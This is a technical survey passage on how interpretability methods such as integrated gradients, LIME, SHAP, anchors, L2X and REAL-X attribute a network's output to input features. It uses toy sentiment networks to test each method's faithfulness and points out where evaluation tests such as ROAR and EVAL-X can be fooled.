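Since no real network fully satisfies all three assumptions, a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method. An explanation simplifies, so it must differ from the network's reasoning somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They leave the measure to future work. Later the same year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*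 (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". A highlight can contain exactly the text a network used and still mislead a reader, for example if the network only counted the commas in it.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

The methods below all compute an attribution from the network's outputs or derivatives. The baseline for the example networks is the empty review (0, 0, 0), which both score as 0.

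The simplest attribution is the gradient. The score for feature i is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This treats a feature as if it could take values between 0 and 1, which the formulas for A and B allow. For network A, which computes a + b − ab, the derivatives are

∂f/∂a = 1 − b, ∂f/∂b = 1 − a, ∂f/∂c = 0

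At the full review, where a = b = c = 1, the gradient is (0, 0, 0), although the two words are the whole reason for the output.

The gradient vanishes because the network is saturated. With "moving" present, the output is already 1, and a slightly weaker "brilliant" would not lower it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show the same effect in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output. They therefore require a non-zero score for a feature whenever an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs.

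Their own method, integrated gradients, meets this requirement by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The review is (α, α, α) at a fraction α of the way along the path, where network A's derivative for "brilliant" is 1 − α. The derivative falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is ½. The same calculation gives ½ for "moving" and 0 for the tag, so the attribution is (½, ½, 0). In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

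The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Huang and colleagues note that if the baseline's output is close to zero, the scores divide the output itself among the features. The usual baseline for images is a black picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with equal outputs on every input get equal attributions, which builds the model assumption into the method. But "every input" includes fractional ones. A third network that computes a + b − a²b gives the same output as A on all eight possible reviews, yet its integrated gradients are (⅓, ⅔, 0), because the two formulas differ when a word is half present. In a real review a word is either present or absent, so for text the scores can depend on behaviour that no real input would trigger.

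The original paper presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and it proves that the method is unique under other sets of requirements.

LIME needs no derivatives, only the network's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues delete random words from the text, or grey out random patches of the image, and run the network on each altered version z. They then look for the surrogate model g that minimises

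Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original input grows, and σ sets how quickly. In their experiments the surrogate is a weighted sum of at most K words or patches, and its weights are the explanation.

For network A, suppose the program uses all eight reviews with equal weights and no limit on complexity. The average output is 1 when "brilliant" is present and ½ when it is absent, so "brilliant" gets a weight of ½. "Moving" gets the same, and the best fit is

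g = ¼ + a/2 + b/2

On the full review, g predicts 1.25, but the network outputs 1. g is also off by 0.25 on each of the other reviews, because no weighted sum can reproduce how the two words overlap.

Giving more weight to nearby reviews improves the prediction but makes the explanation worse. If each deletion cuts a review's weight to a tenth, the prediction for the full review is 1.008, almost exactly right, but the score of each word falls from ½ to 1/11. The surrogate is then nearly flat, like the gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a network is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the altered inputs and showing it to the user. Showing the error would be misleading here, because the weighted error is smaller for the surrogate with the lower word scores.

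Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a constant plus one score for each feature present. They then proved that only one set of scores has three properties:

- The constant and the scores add up to the network's output on the input (local accuracy).
- A feature missing from the input gets a score of zero.
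- If the network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score doesn't fall.

These scores are the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let F be the set of all M features, and f(S) the output when only the features in S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

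where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This amounts to adding the features one at a time, recording how much the output rises when i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. In network A, "brilliant" raises the output from 0 to 1 if it arrives before "moving" and adds nothing if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (½, ½, 0).

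LIME's prediction of 1.25 violates local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee show that the same kind of fit returns the Shapley values with different weights. The full and the empty input get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on both. With three features, the six remaining reviews get equal weights, and the fit for network A becomes a/2 + b/2.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
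|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Equally weighted linear fit | (½, ½, 0), constant ¼ | (0, 0, 1), constant 0 |
| Shapley values | (½, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

All four methods give the same attributions for network B, which outputs c. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also match each other on A, but they don't always match. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all the way along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from 0 to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

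Shapley values also depend on what happens to the missing features. Shanklin and colleagues describe a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo to use Shapley values to choose the reasons in credit notices. The method switches groups of related entries from an approved reference applicant's values to the rejected applicant's, and reports the groups with the largest scores. A different reference applicant could therefore produce different reasons.

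Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method defines f(S) as the network's average output over inputs that share the features in S, rather than using a single baseline. This definition can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose half of all reviews carry the tag, and "brilliant" appears in exactly those reviews. Network B's average output is then ½ over all reviews and 1 over reviews containing "brilliant", because those reviews all carry the tag. The word and the tag each get a score of ¼, although B never uses the word. In practice, programs often treat the features as independent, and "brilliant" then correctly scores zero.

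Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with user studies in which its scores matched human intuition better than those of other methods. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the SHAP paper as one that conflates plausibility with faithfulness.

### Testing an explanation by deleting features

If a rationale contains the features a network relied on, then the network should give much the same output when it sees only the rationale, and a different output when the rationale is missing. DeYoung and colleagues turn these two expectations into scores. Let x be the input, R the rationale and f the network's probability for the label it chose. Then

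sufficiency score = f(R alone) subtracted from f(x)

comprehensiveness score = f(x without R) subtracted from f(x)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone keeps the output high, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls when the rationale is removed. For the rationale {a, b} in the example review, keeping only the rationale gives the input (1, 1, 0), and removing it gives (0, 0, 1).

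| Score for {a, b} | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The same highlight gets the best possible scores for A and the worst possible scores for B, a distinction that people's ratings could not make. For B, the unconvincing rationale {c} gets the best scores. But the two tests don't always agree. For network A, the single word {a} scores 0 on both, which is the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst possible here for comprehensiveness.

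DeYoung and colleagues applied the tests to an attribution by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by score and averaging the results. They compared attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores on their seven datasets. LIME did best on both tests in six of the datasets, and gradients did best on the seventh, a set of articles about clinical trials. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness score was 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention sometimes did worse than random scores, as on the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where its sufficiency score was 0.583 against 0.487 (lower is better). LIME's advantage may be partly undeserved, since it computes its scores by deleting words, as the tests do.

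Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look only at which features the rationale includes. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also checks the sizes of the scores. Let I be a random change to the input, so that the network sees x − I, and let φ be the attribution. The scores predict that the output will fall by φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …, or φ·I for short. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

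INFD = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the change deletes each of the review's three features with probability ½. For network A, the attribution (½, ½, 0) predicts the fall correctly when both words are kept or both are deleted, and is wrong by ½ when only one is deleted. Its infidelity is (0 + ¼ + ¼ + 0)/4 = ⅛. For network B, the same attribution has an infidelity of ⅜, while (0, 0, 1) has an infidelity of 0.

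The attribution with the lowest infidelity for A is (⅜, ⅜, −⅛), at 5/64, or about 0.08. It gives the tag a negative score, although the tag doesn't affect A's output. The negative score lowers infidelity because the words' scores predict too large a fall when only one word is removed, and the tag's score offsets part of that error when the tag is removed too. Low infidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that an attribution gives nonzero scores only to features that the network uses.

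The result also depends on the choice of random change. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the best explanation when the changes are tiny, and that with a particular distribution of deletions the best explanation yields the Shapley values. If the program deletes one feature at a time, the best score for each feature reflects how much the output falls when only that feature is missing. For network A those falls are all zero, so a blank attribution would be perfect. A researcher comparing methods by infidelity must first decide which changes an explanation should predict, and that decision can determine which method scores best.

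### The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs

All these tests run the network on inputs that may be unlike any in its training data, such as a review with half its words missing. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a score may fall after a deletion only because the altered input is so different from the training data. They could not find an experiment that separated this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

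In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this version of the objection too weak. For a given trained network, the change in input must have lowered the output, because nothing else changed. They object instead that the network's response to unnatural inputs depends on things unrelated to what it learned. They imagine a network that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output, a program replaces the word with a special mask symbol that never occurred in training. The network's response to the symbol comes largely from its random starting values and training settings. The explanation depends on that response, although people expect it to reflect what the network learned from its data.

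How much this matters depends partly on how the program removes a word. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on BERT and RoBERTa, training each model ten times on each of two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall as a sign that the input was less unusual for the network. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask symbol or stopped the network from attending to them. Replacing a word's internal code with zeros, a common choice, lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol.

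Hase and colleagues then made such inputs familiar by adding, for every training text, a copy with most of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. When they tried random rationales and kept the best, the comprehensiveness score on a set of yes-or-no questions was 55.8 points for ordinary networks and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Some of the high scores for ordinary networks therefore came from their odd reactions to broken text. However, this remedy explains a network that was trained differently, so it does not help an auditor who has to examine a network already in service.

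*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also relies on retraining, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test deletes a method's highest-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls. The new network is trained on data with these gaps, so any fall should come from lost information. But this measures whether the features were needed for the task, not whether the original network used them. Suppose the tag accompanies nearly every favourable review. With the tag deleted, a new network can learn from the words of praise instead and be just as accurate. The tag would then seem unimportant under ROAR, although network B used nothing else. The paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all of a group of redundant features are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports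 that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

A gentler kind of deletion keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.7 is kept in 70% of trials. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods that give high scores overall, because high scores keep more of the text. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, (¼, ¼, 0) raised to the power ½ becomes (½, ½, 0), which keeps one word on average instead of half a word. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but each trial still gives the network a text with missing words.

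### Replacing words with fluent text

Recent work tries to avoid leaving holes in the input by substituting something natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses fluent altered texts to test attributions for language models that generate text word by word. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input in a similar way for networks that flag unusual events in video.

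*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to build explanations. Ordinary LIME might shorten "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", and the network's response to the shortened text may reveal little about the original sentence. LIME-LLM instead uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps. The language model makes 20 versions of each text, and must keep some words exactly as they are and replace the others. The replacements should preserve the network's label in half of the versions and change it in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs, as ordinary LIME does.

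The method replaces one baseline with another, the language model's substitute word. If the model changes "brilliant" to "excellent" to preserve the label, the output may stay the same even though the network relied on "brilliant", and the surrogate will underestimate the word's importance. If it changes "brilliant" to "dreadful", the score measures the contrast between praise and criticism, not the effect of having no praise. Mihaila and colleagues forbid synonyms for important words when the aim is to change the label, but not when the aim is to preserve it.

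The tests of LIME-LLM used BERT classifiers and 150 texts, 50 each from datasets on sentiment, hate speech and grammar. The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a word people marked gets a higher score than a word they didn't. Random scores would give 0.5. The comparison includes LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
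|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM ranks first on all three datasets, even ahead of integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internals. Its lead over integrated gradients depends on which language model fills the gaps. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.578 on sentiment and 0.550 on hate speech, both below integrated gradients. LLiMe produced no explanation for 86% of the hate speech posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

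Mihaila and colleagues attribute ordinary LIME's poor performance on grammar to broken text, which they think provides no signal. But an attribution without signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on grammar, well above LIME-LLM, and 0.664 on hate speech, which is also higher than LIME-LLM. One possible cause is the sign of the scores, since LIME gives negative scores to words that count against a label. Whatever the cause, these figures are weak evidence that deletion itself was the problem.

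More importantly, the experiment measures how well attributions agree with human rationales, not how faithful they are, although Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as gains in "explanation fidelity". They also included only texts that the network had labelled correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against both practices when testing faithfulness. LIME-LLM's design may also favour agreement with people, because the method preferentially replaces words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its designers used example rationales to adjust the instructions. Network B labels the example review correctly, so the review could have been one of the 150. On this measure, the false attribution (½, ½, 0) would score 1 and the true one, (0, 0, 1), would score 0.

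## The view that an explanation is the part of the input that suffices for the output

Some researchers use the idea behind the sufficiency score to define an explanation as the smallest part of the input that still yields the same output. The definition requires the smallest part because the whole input always yields the same output but explains nothing.

Anyone who can run the network can test such an explanation, and it doesn't assume that features contribute independently. For network A, the attribution (½, ½, 0) doesn't show how the two words overlap, but the explanation that the word "brilliant" suffices is exactly true.

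Keeping part of an input means putting something in place of the rest. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason, their term for a set of features S that is enough to keep the network's label:

- For a baseline sufficient reason, the label stays the same when the other features take fixed values, such as black pixels.
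- For a probabilistic one, the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features take random values from a chosen distribution.
- For a robust one, the label stays the same for every value the other features could take within some range.

On the full review, {a} passes all three tests for network A, because a + b − ab equals 1 whenever a = 1. {b} also passes, and the definition does not favor either. A reader who sees only {a} may wrongly expect the output to change if someone deletes "brilliant". For network B, the smallest sufficient reason is {c}.

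### Learning which features to show

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, fix the size of the explanation at k features and look for the most informative ones. Their method, L2X, trains a selector network that looks at an input x and picks a set S. The aim is to

maximise I(X_S; Y) over all selectors that choose k features

where X_S is what the selector shows and Y is the output of the network being explained. The mutual information I measures how much seeing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input, the set with the lowest expected value of log 1/P(Y | x_S). In other words, the output should be as unsurprising as possible to someone who sees only those features.

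Suppose all eight reviews are equally common and k = 1. Network A outputs 1 on six of them. Someone who sees that "brilliant" is present knows the output, so the surprise is 0. Someone who sees only the tag would assign a probability of ¾ to an output of 1, so the surprise is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The selector should therefore show one of the words of praise on the full review.

For a real network, nobody can compute P(Y | x_S) directly. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second network, g, which predicts the output from the selected features, with the others set to zero. The average logarithm of g's predicted probabilities can't exceed the average for the true probabilities, so, up to a constant, it is a lower bound on the mutual information. L2X trains the selector and g together to raise this bound.

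The number of possible selections is another obstacle. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words from 400, and because each choice is all or nothing, it has no derivative to guide training. L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation. If the selector gives feature i the probability pᵢ, the feature gets the weight

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where Gᵢ is random noise and τ is 0.1. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become weights of 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, which is close to choosing one feature outright. The program draws such weights k times, keeps the highest for each feature and multiplies the input by them. After training, it simply shows the k features that the selector ranks highest. This takes one run of the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP run the original network thousands of times per input.

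Chen and colleagues tried L2X on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews average 231 words. Given only the ten words that L2X selected, the network repeated its original label for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw the ten words matched the network's label on 84.4% of a sample of 500 reviews. For another network, the single sentence that L2X selected preserved the label in about 85% of reviews. On pictures of handwritten 3s and 8s, 4 of the 49 patches preserved the label in 95.8% of cases.

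People who read whole reviews matched the labels slightly less often, at 83.3%. This could mean that L2X removes distractions. But the selector learned from the network's outputs, so it could also pick words that match the network's prediction, such as the few harsh words in a mixed review that the network classified as negative. People would then guess the label well without learning why the network assigned it.

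*Learning to Explain* uses the same objective for every user. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) conditions the mutual information on what the user already knows, so that the few features in an explanation don't repeat that knowledge.

### Rules under which the output almost always stays the same

L2X shows k features however many the decision needs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, instead fix how reliable the explanation must be and let its size vary. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "contains the word brilliant". Its precision is

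Precision(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))]

where z is a randomly altered input that still satisfies rule A, and the bracket counts 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule. As *MAnchors* (2025) formalises the method, it returns the rule with the most coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ is needed because the program estimates precision from a sample.

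Suppose each feature of a review is present half the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision for A | Precision for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1 | ¾ | ½ |
| "Brilliant" present | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Tag present | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| Both words of praise present | ¼ | 1 | ½ |

With τ = 0.95, the anchor for network A is one of the two words of praise, and the anchor for B is the tag. With τ = 0.7, the rule with no conditions would be good enough for A, so A's explanation would be empty.

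The number of possible rules doubles with every extra word in the input, so checking them all is impractical. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a search that builds rules by adding one word at a time to the most promising candidates. In the user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely with anchors than with linear explanations.

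*A Sea of Words* (2022), which analyses anchors for text, gives an example in which four words of a restaurant review form an anchor with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. It also proves that an anchor can omit an important word that occurs many times. If "great" appears five times and the program deletes each copy with probability ½, all five disappear in only 1 of 32 trials on average. A network that responds only to "great" then keeps its label in about 97% of trials even when no words are held fixed, so the anchor is empty.

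Precision, like the result of a deletion test, also depends on how the program alters the input. *GANchors* (2019) notes that the original method's altered pictures are unlike the network's training data, and uses a generative model to make more realistic ones.

### The cost of finding the smallest sufficient reason

A simple way to find a sufficient reason is to drop features one at a time and restore any whose loss would change the label. None of the remaining features can then be dropped, but a smaller sufficient reason may exist. Suppose a network outputs yes if a is present, or if b and c both are, and the input has all three. A program that starts by dropping a will end with {b, c}, although {a} is enough.

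Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete for networks whose units replace negative values with zero. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. The other two kinds are probably harder, because even checking a single candidate is difficult. Checking a robust sufficient reason requires ruling out every change to the remaining features that would alter the output, and finding the smallest one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Checking a probabilistic sufficient reason requires computing a probability over all changes to those features, and finding the smallest one is NP^PP-hard. The proofs for these two kinds extend earlier work on binary inputs by Barceló and colleagues and by Wäldchen and colleagues.

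Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is also hard in general. With n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic sufficient reason at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest, for any ε > 0. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of n whenever the smallest reason is non-empty, so a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly anything better in the worst case. These results don't rule out methods that do well on typical inputs, though such methods often have to simplify the problem first, for instance by grouping features.

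### Networks trained to output their own sufficient reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to produce a sufficient reason along with its label. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, the network runs again on an altered input that keeps S and changes the rest. The loss is

L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

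where L_pred penalises wrong labels, L_faith penalises a different label on the second run, and L_card adds up the feature scores to keep S small. The changes can be a fixed baseline, random values or, for robust sufficient reasons, the most damaging changes that an attack algorithm can find.

In the table, the first figure is the average share of the image that the explanation includes. The second is faithfulness, which here means the share of test images whose label did not change under such an attack on the other pixels. The first three methods explain ordinary networks after training. SIS stands for "sufficient input subsets".

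| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.2%, 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% |

The self-explaining network classified digits 0.15 percentage points more accurately than a network trained in the ordinary way, but it was 1.96 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points less accurate on ImageNet, both collections of photographs. It explained an ImageNet picture in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other methods took two to four and a half minutes.

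The faithfulness figures are less impressive than they look, because the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12. That is a small amount if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so most of the picture stayed visible. Suppose each feature of the example review could fall only from 1 to 0.88. Network A would output at least 0.98 and B at least 0.88, so both would still call the review positive with no features held fixed. The smallest robust sufficient reason for either network would then be the empty set. An explanation of 1.4% of a digit, about 11 pixels, may therefore show mainly that the network withstands small changes. Bassan and colleagues also trained their own networks, but not the ordinary networks in the comparison, against the kind of attack used in the test.

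The choice of what replaces the other pixels can greatly change the result. For an ordinary digit network, explanations from Anchors kept the label in 97.5% of cases under attack and 91.1% with random pixels, but only 16.1% with black pixels. A network that Bassan and colleagues trained with black pixels kept the label in 96.5% of cases, but its explanations covered 23.7% of the picture and its accuracy fell by 1.26 points. When they trained with random pixels instead, the explanations covered only 0.65% of the picture, about five pixels, and kept the label in 99.1% of cases.

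On text, the explanations were much longer. When the other words were replaced with BERT's mask symbol, the explanations kept 29% of a film review and preserved the label in 98.1% of cases. With random replacement words, they kept 49.7% of a review and 53.7% of a sentence pair, and preserved the label in about 95% of cases. Accuracy fell by less than a point in each experiment. But half a review is hardly a concise explanation, and some of the selections near 50% may be arbitrary. When Bassan and colleagues made the size penalty ξ very small on digits, explanations settled at 50% of the picture, which they attribute to feature scores that had barely moved from their random starting values. The same may have happened with some of the text.

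### Building a simpler input

A program can also build a new input that keeps what mattered to the network, without selecting parts of the old one. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, do this for a network's internal values. If a photograph produces the values Φ₀ at some layer, they search for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

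starting from random noise. The first part is small when x produces nearly the same values as the photograph. The second penalises images that look unnatural because they have extreme pixel values or abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The same search on network A, with the output as Φ and the number of features present as R, would end at (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) if λ were small. These inputs match the sufficient reasons {a} and {b}.

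Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the values at each layer of an image classifier. Reconstructions from the early layers nearly matched the originals. Reconstructing from the same values in the deepest layers produced several different images, including some with copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes, so the bird's exact position and size can't have mattered much to the output.

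A person can recognise the flamingo partly because of the penalty R. For the last layer, the average error was 8.5% of the typical distance between the values for two different photographs. Weakening R a hundredfold reduced the error to 5.3%. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that with a much weaker penalty, the reconstructions barely resemble natural images, although the network's values still match closely. Many images would therefore produce nearly the same values in the network, and R selects ones that people can recognise.

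Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, make simplicity an explicit goal. They measure an image's complexity as −log p_G(x), where p_G(x) is the probability that a generative model G assigns to it. Such models tend to give visually simpler images higher probabilities. In their method, SimpleBits, one network simplifies the training images and a classifier takes a training step on the results. The simplifier's loss combines the complexity of its images with the classifier's errors, including its errors on the original images after that step. If only the simplified images counted, the simplifier could turn every image of a class into the same image. The classifier would then do well, but the simplified images would show only which class the simplifier had assigned.

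When each picture showed a digit next to an item of clothing and only the digit determined the label, SimpleBits removed the clothing. In another test, the label depended on whether a photograph had horizontal or vertical stripes. SimpleBits left only the tips of the vertical stripes. The tips are enough to distinguish the two labels, but a person who saw a simplified picture from the horizontal class would not learn that the label depended on stripes.

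Schirrmeister and colleagues also simplify pictures for a trained network. They shrink the network's parameters to simulate forgetting, then look for a simple picture that would restore them much as the original would. In six misclassified photographs, the simplified versions suggested causes such as black dots, a treetop or an unusual colour. Removing the suspected cause from the original photograph corrected the label in all six. These removals are better evidence than a plausible picture because they test the explanation on the network, but six chosen examples can't show how often the method works.

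### When the choice of features gives away the answer

L2X trains its selector together with the network g, so the selector's choice of feature can come to encode the output. For example, network B's output depends only on the tag. If the selector shows one feature, it could show the entry for "brilliant" whenever B outputs 1 and the entry for "moving" whenever B outputs 0. The network g could then infer the output from which entry it received, whether or not the word was present, provided that g can distinguish a hidden entry from an absent word, as it can if a special symbol marks hidden entries. The selected feature would predict the output perfectly, but the explanation would never show the tag.

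Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that methods reward such codes when they train the selector and predictor jointly and penalise each extra feature. If the input determines the label and there are no more labels than features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. Pictures of handwritten digits have 10 labels and 784 pixels, so a single pixel is enough. When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X to one pixel, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network given the whole picture.

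Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator network trained to predict the label from inputs that each have about half their features removed at random. Because the pattern of missing features is unrelated to the label, the evaluator has to learn from the values of the remaining features. On the single pixels selected by L2X, its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing. For INVASE, another jointly trained method, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

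Jethani and colleagues then used the same kind of predictor to train a selector in a method called REAL-X. It scored 93.8% on the digits with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. They also trained four methods to select regions of chest X-rays that distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last at 3.57.

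Jointly trained methods can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative about the risk of death. With a normal level, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows the right image can omit the troponin level, because the choice of image already reveals it to the predictor. In three artificial datasets with such a controlling feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE.

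Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem exactly. Let v be the set of features shown, a their values, and E_v = 1 the event that the selector chose v. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v when the values are known, so that

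P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

If half of all reviews contain the tag, independently of their words, then the probability that network B outputs 1 is ½ given that "brilliant" is present. The probability rises to 1 given that the selector chose to show "brilliant", so the selector encodes.

A strict sufficient reason can't encode in this way, because its values already determine the output and the choice of features adds no information. But this holds only for the inputs on which the reason is sufficient. The digit network with five-pixel explanations simultaneously learned to choose the pixels and to respond to them amid random noise. Five pixels of a real digit would probably not determine its label, so the network may have learned a code. The comparison's measures of size and faithfulness could not detect such a code.

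Several existing tests also fail to detect codes. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that a network retrained on altered inputs can learn the label from the locations of the removed features. This affects ROAR, which deletes features and retrains the network. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. In their example, two signals u and v and a switch s are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches u 90% of the time if s = 1, and matches v 90% of the time if s = 0. The selector shows whichever signal matters and hides the switch. Once that signal is removed, the remaining features can't predict the label, so ROAR doesn't detect the encoding.

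EVAL-X does better here, but it can still prefer an explanation that encodes if only one feature is allowed. It scores an explanation by the average log probability of the correct label given the shown values. If we don't know why the selector showed u = 1, a label of 1 is only 70% likely, so the selector scores 0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3, or about −0.44. Always showing u involves no encoding, but it scores only −0.61. Showing the relevant signal together with the switch scores −0.33, the best possible, so EVAL-X picks this explanation, which doesn't encode, if two features are allowed.

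Puli and colleagues add a penalty to close this gap. Their score, STRIPE-X, is

EVAL-X − α × (average mutual information between E_v and y, given the values shown)

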